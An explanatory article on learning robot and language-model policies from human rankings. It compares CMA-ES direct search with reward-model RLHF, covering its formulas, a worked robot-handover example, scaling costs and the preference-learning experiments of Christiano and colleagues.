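# Learning policies from human rankings: direct search with evolution strategies or a learned reward model

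## What are the two approaches, and what does "model-free" mean here?

Preference-based policy learning is a branch of machine learning in which people teach a robot, a game-playing program or a language model by judging which of its behaviours they prefer. The more usual method is to write a formula that scores behaviour and have a computer search for high scores, but for many tasks nobody can write the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but a scoring formula has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a vacuum-cleaning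 robot that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, which means it can also earn the reward by covering the dirt up.

Learning changes the policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that is set by numerical parameters. A simple robot controller may have two parameters, while a large neural network may have billions. One complete run of a policy is a rollout, which many papers call a trajectory or an episode. For a robot arm, a rollout might be a single attempt to pass someone a cup. For a language model, it is one full response, and each word or word fragment counts as an action.

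Reinforcement learning is the improvement of a policy by trial and error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its standard form. The environment is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the learner receives a number $R(s, a)$, the reward. The rewards along a rollout $\tau$ add up to its return:

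$$R(\tau) = R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. Learning from preferences is the same problem without $R$. Instead, a judge, usually a person, can watch some rollouts and rank them.

### Why people rank and do not score

A judge could instead score every rollout out of 100. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that such a score can take 100 values, whereas a comparison of two items yields a single bit. But across a variety of tasks, it found that the noise per answer was often significantly higher for scores, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when they had little enough noise. If both sorts of answer had the same kind of error, comparisons could never do better, because scores can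 be sorted into an order and the data processing inequality implies that no manipulation of data adds information to it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that experiments show this assumption about error to be false.

One likely reason is that a judge who scores rollouts has to apply the same scale to each one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a judgment of a single item lacks the reference point that a comparison provides. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and equally useful for learning.

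Ranking more than two rollouts at once yields more comparisons per judgement. A full ranking of four rollouts, for example, orders all six pairs. With text, the judge can also read the context once and then compare several answers. But a long list is harder to rank than a pair, and Wirth and colleagues think it unclear whether people can convey the additional information reliably. Kaufmann and colleagues report that because each comparison carries so little information, a learner can easily credit the wrong feature of the behaviour.

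### Two routes from a ranking to a policy

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common ways for a robot to learn from a judge's ranking of a handful of rollouts.

Direct search passes the ranking to a black-box optimiser, a program that tries out parameter settings and uses their ranks to choose the next ones. It needs no derivatives and no knowledge of how a setting leads to its rank. Evolution strategies are black-box optimisers that draw a set of parameter vectors, the population, from a probability distribution. The robot performs a rollout with each vector, the judge ranks the rollouts, and the optimiser moves the distribution towards the vectors that did well. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the distribution's shape and scale. It suits human judges because, as Dennler and colleagues stress, it requires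 only an order, not numerical values. Old rankings affect later choices only through the optimiser's current state.

The other approach puts a reward model between the judge and the policy. A reward model is a function, often a neural network, that gives any behaviour a score. It is trained to match the judgements collected so far as closely as possible, and the policy then learns from its scores as if they were ordinary rewards. This lets the policy learn from rollouts that no person has watched. Christiano and colleagues trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots this way while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to judge scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. The reward model and the policy still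 take turns to improve.

Wirth and colleagues call these approaches "direct" and "surrogate-based". A surrogate can also be a function that predicts which of two options the judge would prefer without scoring either one. The field's names don't separate the two approaches as clearly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually implies a reward model, and many writers associate the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, with direct methods. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Christiano's paper, often cited as a founding work of RLHF, uses the older term for its own work.

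### Two meanings of "model-free"

In this comparison, the "model" in "model-free" and "model-based" is a model of the judge. Direct search doesn't fit one, so it is model-free, while learning through a reward model is model-based.

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the same words concern the environment. A model-based method learns how the world responds to actions, for instance where a cup ends up when the gripper opens, and uses that knowledge to find a policy. A model-free method learns a policy directly. By this standard, training on a reward model is usually model-free. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF for language models, learns no transition function $P$. The textbook definition, which Kaufmann and colleagues repeat, counts both $P$ and the reward function $R$ as parts of the model, so a learned reward function is arguably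 half of one. In practice, the label depends on whether a method learns the transitions. Wirth and colleagues apply "model-free" to methods that neither assume nor approximate the dynamics of the environment, regardless of what those methods learn about the judge.

"Model-free" can mean having no model of the environment or no model of the human judge, which makes some paper titles confusing. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) estimates the expert's reward function from comparisons, so it does use a model of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) has a subtitle that begins with "Model-Free Algorithm", although its main title already rules out a reward model. Readers therefore have to check which model is absent, and direct search with CMA-ES uses neither.

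A more serious confusion arises because people tend to compare CMA-ES on rankings with PPO on a reward model, which differ in two ways. One is whether the method learns a model of the judge. The other is whether it updates the policy's parameters by black-box search or by following a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest. These choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

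| | Black-box search changes the policy | A gradient changes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No learned model of the judge** | CMA-ES on human rankings (Busa-Fekete and colleagues) | Gradient estimated from comparisons (Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*) |
| **Learned model of the judge** | CMA-ES on a reward model (Akrour and colleagues) | Policy gradient on a reward model (Christiano and colleagues) |

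The entries on the left come from the catalogue of algorithms in Wirth and colleagues. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) ranked policies by asking for comparisons of their rollouts, dropped a candidate once a statistical bound showed it to be inferior, and used CMA-ES to generate new ones. Akrour and colleagues (2014) first fitted a function to the expert's preferences and, in one version of their method, ran CMA-ES on that function. An evolution strategy can therefore be combined with a reward model, which matters for a fair comparison. If CMA-ES on rankings performs worse than PPO on a reward model, the cause may be the missing reward model or the optimiser.

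Zhang and Ying estimate a gradient without a reward model. They shift the policy's parameters by a small random vector, run the old and the shifted policy, and have people compare the resulting rollouts. If the shifted policy wins most of the votes, it is probably better, and its share of the votes indicates by how much. Repeating this with many random shifts gives the gradient estimate. The method is closely related to an evolution strategy, since both try out nearby parameter vectors and move towards the better ones, so the table's columns overlap somewhat. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also belongs in the upper right-hand cell.

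### From rewards to choices

To turn a share of votes into a difference in quality, Zhang and Ying have to assume something about how judges choose. So does anyone who fits a reward model. The assumption takes the form of a link function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that the judge prefers the better behaviour. By far the most common choice is the logistic curve, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

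$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". If rollouts A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the judge prefers A to B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and A to C with probability of about 0.88. If two rollouts have equal rewards, the judge prefers each with probability 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

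The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to all three rewards would change no probability, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Doubling every reward would keep the judge's preferences in the same order but raise the chance of choosing A over B from 0.73 to 0.88, so the scale reflects how consistently the judge chooses.

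One justification for the formula assumes that each option has a fixed value that everyone shares plus a random part that varies from person to person, and that people pick the option with the larger total. If the random part follows a normal distribution, the link function is the cumulative normal curve and the model is called probit. A slightly different distribution, the Gumbel, gives the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ying consider these two models often the most accurate and the easiest to use when the options are close in value.

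The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks a favourite from the whole set, removes it, picks a favourite from what remains, and continues until nothing is left. For rollouts in the order $\tau_1$ (best) to $\tau_K$ (worst), the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_{i+1})} + \dots + e^{R(\tau_K)}}$$

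With A, B and C as before, A comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1 + e^0)$, about 0.67, and B then beats C with probability 0.73. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the product, 0.49, so even a judge whose tastes match these rewards exactly gives that ranking only about half the time. The reverse ranking, C, B, A, has probability 0.02. For two rollouts, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

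*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* fits its reward model with Bradley-Terry when the judge sees pairs and with Plackett-Luce when it sees groups. Developers of language models often collect rankings and then split them into pairs. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, labellers typically rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for a Bradley-Terry reward model. CMA-ES uses the ranking directly, without either formula or any assumption about how the judge arrived at it.

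### A robot handover

Researchers often test these methods on robots that hand things to people. Wirth and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm learned from people's preferences how to pass them a bottle, and Dennler and colleagues had participants teach a different arm to hand over objects. The task suits preference learning because some people want the object as quickly as possible, while others want the arm to move cautiously.

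A small invented case makes the two approaches easier to compare. The robot's policy has two adjustable parameters, the speed of the final approach and the height at which the hand stops. Zero is the default for both, in arbitrary units, so a negative number means slower or lower than usual. The robot tries four candidates:

- 1 = (1.0, 0.5), fast and rather high
- 2 = (0.4, −1.0), fairly fast and low
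- 3 = (−0.8, 0.6), slow and rather high
- 4 = (−0.5, −1.2), slow and low

A person takes the object from the robot four times and ranks the handovers 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst.

Both of the faster handovers beat both of the slower ones, which suggests that this person likes speed. Height seems to count as well, because candidate 3 was slower than candidate 4 and still did better. CMA-ES would use the order to decide where to draw its next candidates. With a reward model, the order would be evidence about an unknown function of speed and height. If the person had ranked at random, each of the 24 possible orders would have had about a 4% chance, so a single ranking is some evidence of a preference but hardly proof. The ranking also doesn't show how much better one candidate was than another. Candidate 2 may have been nearly as good as candidate 1 or far worse.

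## How does CMA-ES improve a policy when it sees only a ranking?

CMA-ES draws its candidate policies from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, a cloud of points that is densest in the middle. For the handover robot, each point is one combination of speed and height.

Three quantities describe the cloud. The mean $m$ is its centre and the current best guess at a good policy. The step size $\sigma$ sets its overall spread. The covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape, which can be wide in speed and narrow in height, or stretched along a diagonal so that faster candidates also tend to have a lower hand.

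The shape of the sampling distribution matters because a policy's parameters rarely have equal effects. *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies* (Hansen and Ostermeier, 2001) compared evolution strategies with and without adaptation of the covariance matrix, which sets this shape, on mathematical test functions. On perfectly scaled functions, the two performed about equally well. On moderately distorted functions, adapting the matrix made the search three to ten times faster. On badly distorted functions whose parameters also interacted, it usually made the search faster by several orders of magnitude.

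Hansen's tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), gives a later version of the algorithm with default values for nearly every setting. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that offers more than 14 million variants of the algorithm and still takes its standard constants from the tutorial.

### From a ranking to a new distribution

An iteration starts with $\lambda$ random draws, each of which is the parameter vector of one candidate policy:

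$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

The vector $y_k$ is the step from the mean to candidate $k$, measured in units of $\sigma$. The robot performs a rollout with each candidate, and the judge ranks the rollouts. The vector $y_{i:\lambda}$ denotes the step to the $i$-th best candidate.

The mean then moves to a weighted average of the better half, $\mu = \lfloor \lambda/2 \rfloor$ candidates:

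$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma \langle y \rangle_w, \qquad \langle y \rangle_w = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i \, y_{i:\lambda}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{\mu} \left(\ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln j\right)}$$

The weights add up to 1 and depend only on position in the ranking. With ten candidates, the best five get about 46%, 27%, 16%, 9% and 3%. Because the weights are unequal, the average smooths out less randomness than it would with five equal weights. Hansen measures this with $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum w_i^2$, which is about 3.2 here and appears in several of the other formulas.

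The step size depends on an evolution path, a running sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves gradually fade:

$$p_\sigma \leftarrow a_\sigma\, p_\sigma + \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}} \left(1 - a_\sigma^2\right)}\; C^{-1/2} \langle y \rangle_w$$

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathrm{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0, I) \rVert} - 1 \right) \right)$$

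The constant $c_\sigma$ controls how quickly old moves fade, since $a_\sigma = 1 - c_\sigma$ is the share of the path kept at each iteration, and $d_\sigma$ damps the change in step size. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that moves in different directions have comparable lengths. The denominator is the average length the path would have if the rankings were random. When successive moves point the same way, the path grows longer than that and $\sigma$ increases, because fewer, larger steps could cover the same distance. When the moves cancel each other out, the path is short and $\sigma$ shrinks, which is useful once the mean is hovering around a good policy.

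A second path, without the factor $C^{-1/2}$ and with its own surviving share $a_c = 1 - c_c$, goes into the covariance matrix:

$$p_c \leftarrow a_c\, p_c + \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}} \left(1 - a_c^2\right)}\; \langle y \rangle_w$$

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i \, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

Multiplying a vector by its own transpose gives a matrix that stretches the cloud along that vector. The term with $c_1$ is the rank-one update, and the term with $c_\mu$ is the rank-$\mu$ update. ("Rank" here means matrix rank, not the judge's ranking.) Both updates make steps like the successful ones more likely.

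The rank-$\mu$ update uses every successful candidate but loses each step's sign, since $y$ and $-y$ give the same matrix. Two steps that cancel out therefore have the same effect on the matrix as two steps in one direction. The evolution path adds up the steps with their signs, so it distinguishes steady progress from zigzagging. Hansen and Ostermeier used only the rank-one update. In his tutorial, Hansen credits the rank-$\mu$ update to Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003), who wanted to make good use of large populations on parallel computers. According to the tutorial, the rank-$\mu$ update matters most in large populations and the evolution path in small ones, which are more likely when one person does all the ranking.

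Both paths start at zero and $C$ starts as the identity matrix, which makes the cloud round. The user chooses the initial mean and step size. Hansen advises making $\sigma$ large enough that the best setting of each parameter lies within about three $\sigma$ of the mean.

### The handover robot's next guess

In the handover example, the person ranked candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Suppose the robot began with mean (0, 0), $\sigma = 1$ and the identity matrix as $C$, so that each candidate's parameters are also its step. With four candidates, the unscaled weights of the best two are $\ln 2.5 - \ln 1 \approx 0.916$ and $\ln 2.5 - \ln 2 \approx 0.223$. Dividing by their sum gives 0.804 and 0.196, and the new mean is

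$$m = 0.804 \, (1.0,\ 0.5) + 0.196 \, (0.4,\ -1.0) \approx (0.88,\ 0.21)$$

The robot's best guess is now a fast handover at slightly above the default height.

The other two quantities change less. The path $p_\sigma$ has a length of 0.88, against an expected 1.25, partly because it started from zero. With Hansen's default constants, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.92. The covariance matrix becomes

$$C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

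The next handovers will therefore vary slightly more in speed (standard deviation about 0.92) than in height (about 0.84). Nearly all of the difference comes from the rank-one update, which has a learning rate of 0.16, compared with 0.017 for the rank-$\mu$ update.

The example uses four candidates to keep the arithmetic short. The default for two parameters is six, and Hansen warns that smaller populations can work much worse.

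### Why an order is enough

The judge's answer enters these formulas only through the index $i{:}\lambda$, which identifies the candidate ranked $i$th out of $\lambda$. If the person's enjoyment of the four handovers were 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 10, 9, 2 and 1, the order would not change, so the new mean, step size and covariance matrix would be the same. In general, CMA-ES behaves identically on an objective $f$ and on $g(f)$ for any strictly increasing function $g$, given the same random draws.

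Hansen and Ostermeier made this invariance one of four requirements for any method of adapting the distribution. It means that a person doesn't have to score on a consistent scale, and that one very high score can't pull the search towards a single candidate. But it holds only if the order stays the same. If a judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the rewards makes the judge more consistent, which changes some of the rankings that CMA-ES receives. Random rollouts can also make it unclear which policy should rank higher.

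CMA-ES was also designed so that random rankings cause no systematic drift. If the person had no preference, the mean would still wander, but its average change would be zero. Movement that continues in one direction over many iterations is therefore evidence of a real preference.

A drawback of using only the order is that a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If the person had ranked candidate 2 above candidate 1, the new mean would have been (0.52, −0.71), well below the default height instead of slightly above it. If the two handovers had been almost equally good, a sensible compromise would have been near their average, (0.7, −0.25), but CMA-ES would have moved the mean to one side or the other based on a very slight preference.

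CMA-ES can recover some of this information over several rankings, because a stronger preference has a more consistent effect on which candidates win. If height barely matters to the person, the winners' heights will vary from one ranking to the next and their effects will largely cancel out, while the winners' speeds will keep moving the search in the same direction.

Ties are also a problem, because the formulas need an order. Hansen mentions increasing the step size when several candidates have equal values. Near-ties may be common when people do the ranking. Dennler and colleagues point out that many draws from a normal distribution lie close to the mean, so the robot's behaviours can look alike and the rankings become noisier.

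The default algorithm compares candidates only within an iteration, so the person never has to remember handovers from earlier iterations. Some options in de Nobel and colleagues' program do require comparisons across iterations. One keeps the best old candidates in competition with the new ones, and another sets the step size by ranking the current and previous populations together. Several of Hansen's standard stopping rules also compare objective values across iterations. Without scores, the user can stop when the search distribution has become very narrow or when the person is satisfied.

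### What the losing half contributes

In the basic version, swapping candidates 3 and 4 changes nothing, because both have zero weight in the mean and in the covariance matrix. A judge could save some effort by setting the worse half aside and ordering only the better half. If the judge has already ranked all the candidates, the order within the worse half goes unused.

Active CMA-ES gives the losing candidates negative weights in the covariance update. The basic version lets the cloud of candidates shrink gradually in directions that bring no success, while the active version directly shrinks it in directions that led to poor candidates. Hansen's tutorial includes negative weights by default, but de Nobel and colleagues make them optional, so two CMA-ES programs may treat the same ranking differently.

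The mean doesn't use negative weights. In the handover example it stays at (0.88, 0.21), and the covariance matrix changes only a little:

| Version and ranking | Variance in speed | Variance in height | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with 3 above 4 or 4 above 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Active, with 3 above 4 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Active, with 4 above 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

These differences are tiny because the learning rate $c_\mu$ is so low with four candidates, but they can add up over a long run. *Benchmarking a Weighted Negative Covariance Matrix Update on the BBOB-2010 Noiseless Testbed* compared the two versions on 24 test functions with 2 to 40 parameters. The active version was faster on nine of the 12 functions that had essentially one peak or valley, especially with more parameters, and it wasn't significantly worse on any of the 24. These functions had no noise,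 but a person may rank the worst candidates less carefully than the best, and negative weights would then feed careless answers into the search.

### One rank for a whole rollout

A handover may involve hundreds of motor commands, but the person's ranking gives the whole movement a single position. If candidate 2 reached out smoothly and then let go too early, its second place reflects both. CMA-ES learns which parameters matter by comparing whole candidates, not single actions, so even a parameter that affects only the moment of release is evaluated by the rank of the entire handover.

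A policy-gradient method can do better than CMA-ES if it has a reward for each step, since it can make good commands more likely and bad ones less so. That advantage is much smaller if the only reward arrives at the end of the rollout. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to answer a question by passing it between larger language models for up to five turns. The only feedback was whether the final answer was right. A simplified form of CMA-ES did better than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They suggest that each of the roughly 10,000 parameters affected the final result too little for a gradient to stand out from the noise.

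The result shows that whole-rollout credit can work, but not that a person could provide it. Each iteration ran about 32 candidates 16 times each, for a total of around 512 runs. A computer can grade that many answers automatically, but a person is unlikely to watch 512 handovers for one update.

Because CMA-ES works with whole rollouts, the policy can be any program with numerical parameters, even if it isn't differentiable. CMA-ES can also use a consequence at the end of a long rollout as easily as an immediate one, as long as the judge takes it into account.

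In the handover example, the optimiser retains nothing from past rankings except its current state, which consists of ten numbers: two for the mean, one for $\sigma$, three for the covariance matrix and four for the two paths. It can't reanalyse an old ranking unless the designer adds a separate model of past results. Because the distribution describes one particular set of parameters, a policy with a different structure would need new rankings.

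### What more parameters cost

The default population is $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$, which grows very slowly with the number of parameters $n$. Hansen recommends keeping the defaults, except for raising $\lambda$ and perhaps slowing the covariance updates when evaluations are noisy. A larger population makes the search slower, but usually more robust and less likely to converge to a local optimum.

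The covariance matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, so it grows much faster than the population. A few candidates provide little evidence about so many numbers, so the matrix's learning rates have to fall roughly as $1/n^2$. The last column below, calculated from Hansen's default rates for the basic version, gives the number of iterations after which earlier rankings keep only 37% of their original weight in $C$. This is a rough guide to how long the cloud needs to take on a new shape.

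| Parameters | Candidates per ranking | Candidates that move the mean | Separate entries in $C$ | Iterations to renew most of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| 100 | 17 | 8 | 5,050 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 12 | 500,500 | 81,000 |

For ten parameters, 28 iterations require about 280 handovers, which a patient group of people could rank. For 1,000 parameters, the same calculation gives nearly 2 million handovers.

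The policy can improve long before then, because the mean moves after every ranking and the step size adapts much faster than the shape. If the landscape is one long valley, evolution paths also make the number of rollouts needed to learn its direction proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$, according to Hansen. But even on the simplest landscape, a perfectly round bowl, the best rate he gives shrinks the distance to the best policy by a factor of about 1.28 every $n$ rollouts. Halving that distance would then take roughly 28 rollouts with ten parameters and 2,800 with 1,000.

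Computing time is less of a problem when people do the judging. Drawing candidates requires decomposing the covariance matrix $C$, which takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ parameters. Programs do this only occasionally, so the average time per candidate grows as about $n^2$. Hansen's estimate for a Pentium 4, a desktop processor from the early 2000s, works out to 0.03 seconds per candidate for 1,000 parameters, far less time than a person needs to watch a handover.

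Memory also grows with $n^2$. *LM-CMA* (2015) put the practical limit at around 10,000 parameters, beyond which the matrix cannot be stored efficiently. An ordinary computer can now hold a matrix of that size, which takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, but the matrix for a language model with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries.

### Simpler clouds for larger policies

Some newer versions speed up the calculation without simplifying the cloud. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) replaces the matrix with an archive of past steps and proves that the candidates follow the same distribution as in standard CMA-ES. This avoids the slow matrix decomposition, but the algorithm still has to learn an equally detailed shape for the cloud from the judge's rankings.

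To reduce the number of rankings as well, designers restrict the shapes that the cloud can take. With 10,000 parameters, the choices look like this:

| Type of cloud | Numbers that describe its shape | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | about 50 million | Any combination of parameters |
| Low-rank | about 310,000 | A few dozen important directions |
| Diagonal | 10,000 | A separate spread for each parameter |
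| Isotropic | none besides $\sigma$ | The same spread in every direction |

A diagonal cloud, as in separable CMA-ES, could reflect that the person cares about speed more than height, but not that a faster handover should also be lower. De Nobel and colleagues tested this limitation on two versions of the same function. The diagonal method did well when the parameters were independent and badly when the function was rotated so that they interacted.

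Xu and colleagues used the diagonal form for their 10,000 parameters because the parameters seemed to interact weakly. According to their theory, the diagonal form needs about $n$ iterations of calibration, here 10,000, before it makes steady progress. Their budget of at most 40,000 evaluations ran out long before that point, so their success must have come mostly from the early phase of the search.

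Low-rank methods keep some of the interactions between parameters. Loshchilov (2014), in *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization*, stored a limited number of direction vectors and found that 20 or 30 could be enough for problems with more than 1,000 interacting parameters. Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer (2017), in *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization*, increased the number of vectors with the logarithm of $n$ and tested the method on up to 8,192 parameters. It needed fewer evaluations than a full-matrix method on many of the six test functions and always finished sooner, in some cases by a factor of 100. All six functions had simple formulas and exact values, so their outputs are much easier to judge than a person's handover preferences.

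An isotropic cloud is always round, so the algorithm has very little to learn. De Nobel and colleagues found that it still worked well on some functions, but it is inefficient when a small change in one parameter matters as much as a large change in another. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes CMA-ES as very successful with low to medium numbers of parameters and names OpenAI-ES, a simpler evolution strategy, as the one researchers have scaled up to larger problems. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) goes further, fine-tuning language models with low-rank random changes to their weights.

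Another solution is to make the policy smaller. *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding* (2026) used CMA-ES to train a neural network that decides the order of steps in a physics calculation. The network had only 241 parameters because methods like CMA-ES work best with few. Before the search began, the network learned to imitate a conventional strategy, which gave CMA-ES a reasonable starting mean. A robot could similarly start from a demonstration, so that the person would first rank passable handovers instead of random movements.

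## How does a learned reward model turn the same rankings into a policy?

CMA-ES discards each ranking after a single update. Reward learning instead keeps the judge's rankings as training data and fits a scoring function that makes them likely.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their version of this method in June 2017. Akrour and colleagues had earlier taken the same basic approach on small problems, with a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, which let them apply the method to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games.

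### Learning a reward from short clips

People in this system compare two clips, each one to two seconds long, rather than ranking whole rollouts. They pick the better clip, call it a tie or answer "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, viewers spent much of their time working out what was going on, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

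The reward model is a neural network that gives a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each time step, based on what the agent observed and what it did. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers:

$$\hat R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two clips into $\hat P(A \succ B)$, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons collected so far:

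$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A, B, \mu)} \Big[ \mu \log \hat P(A \succ B) + (1 - \mu) \log \hat P(B \succ A) \Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B and ½ for a tie. "Can't tell" answers don't count. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the network gave the person's answer a probability of 0.73, and 1.31 if it gave that answer a probability of 0.27.

People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random and replaced $\hat P$ with $0.9 \hat P + 0.05$. This limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward. For example, an answer that the network gave a probability of 0.001 adds 3.0 to the loss instead of 6.9.

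They also trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. The program considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people those on which the networks' predictions differed most. This disagreement is only a rough guide to which answers would be most useful, and on some tasks selecting pairs this way did worse than picking them at random.

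### Training the policy while the labels arrive

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually earns from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) derives this type of formula and shows that it needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$ and so drop out of the gradient.

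Policy training, human judging and reward model training ran asynchronously in parallel. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy was learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient methods, which are robust to such changes. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

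In the robot experiments, judges made a quarter of the comparisons on clips of a policy that still acted at random, and the rest at a gradually falling rate. Judges have to keep comparing clips because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, and without fresh labels the reward model can reward badly wrong behavior.

### How close it came to the true reward

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a scoring formula and hid the formula from the learner. They compared learning from human judges with learning from a simulated judge, which always chose the clip with the higher true score, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score itself. The human judges followed instructions, such as to prefer the clip in which the one-legged Hopper robot moved further to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. These experiments therefore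 tested whether comparisons can convey a known goal, which is easier than capturing someone's personal taste.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear improvement in most games, with mixed results against the true reward |
| Backflips by the Hopper robot | 900 | Repeated flips with upright landings |
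| Running on one leg | 800 | The two-legged Cheetah robot moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes a task easier to learn. On the Ant task, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

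The method fell short more often on Atari. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained with the simulated judge never matched those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they came close but learned more slowly. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a simulated set 40% smaller, and with human judges the policy failed to beat the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, by contrast, human judges produced a better player than training on the true reward did. Random exploration rarely passes another car, so training on the true reward struggled, while people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

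Each result with human judges on these benchmark tasks comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers themselves judged the backflip and the other two new behaviours.

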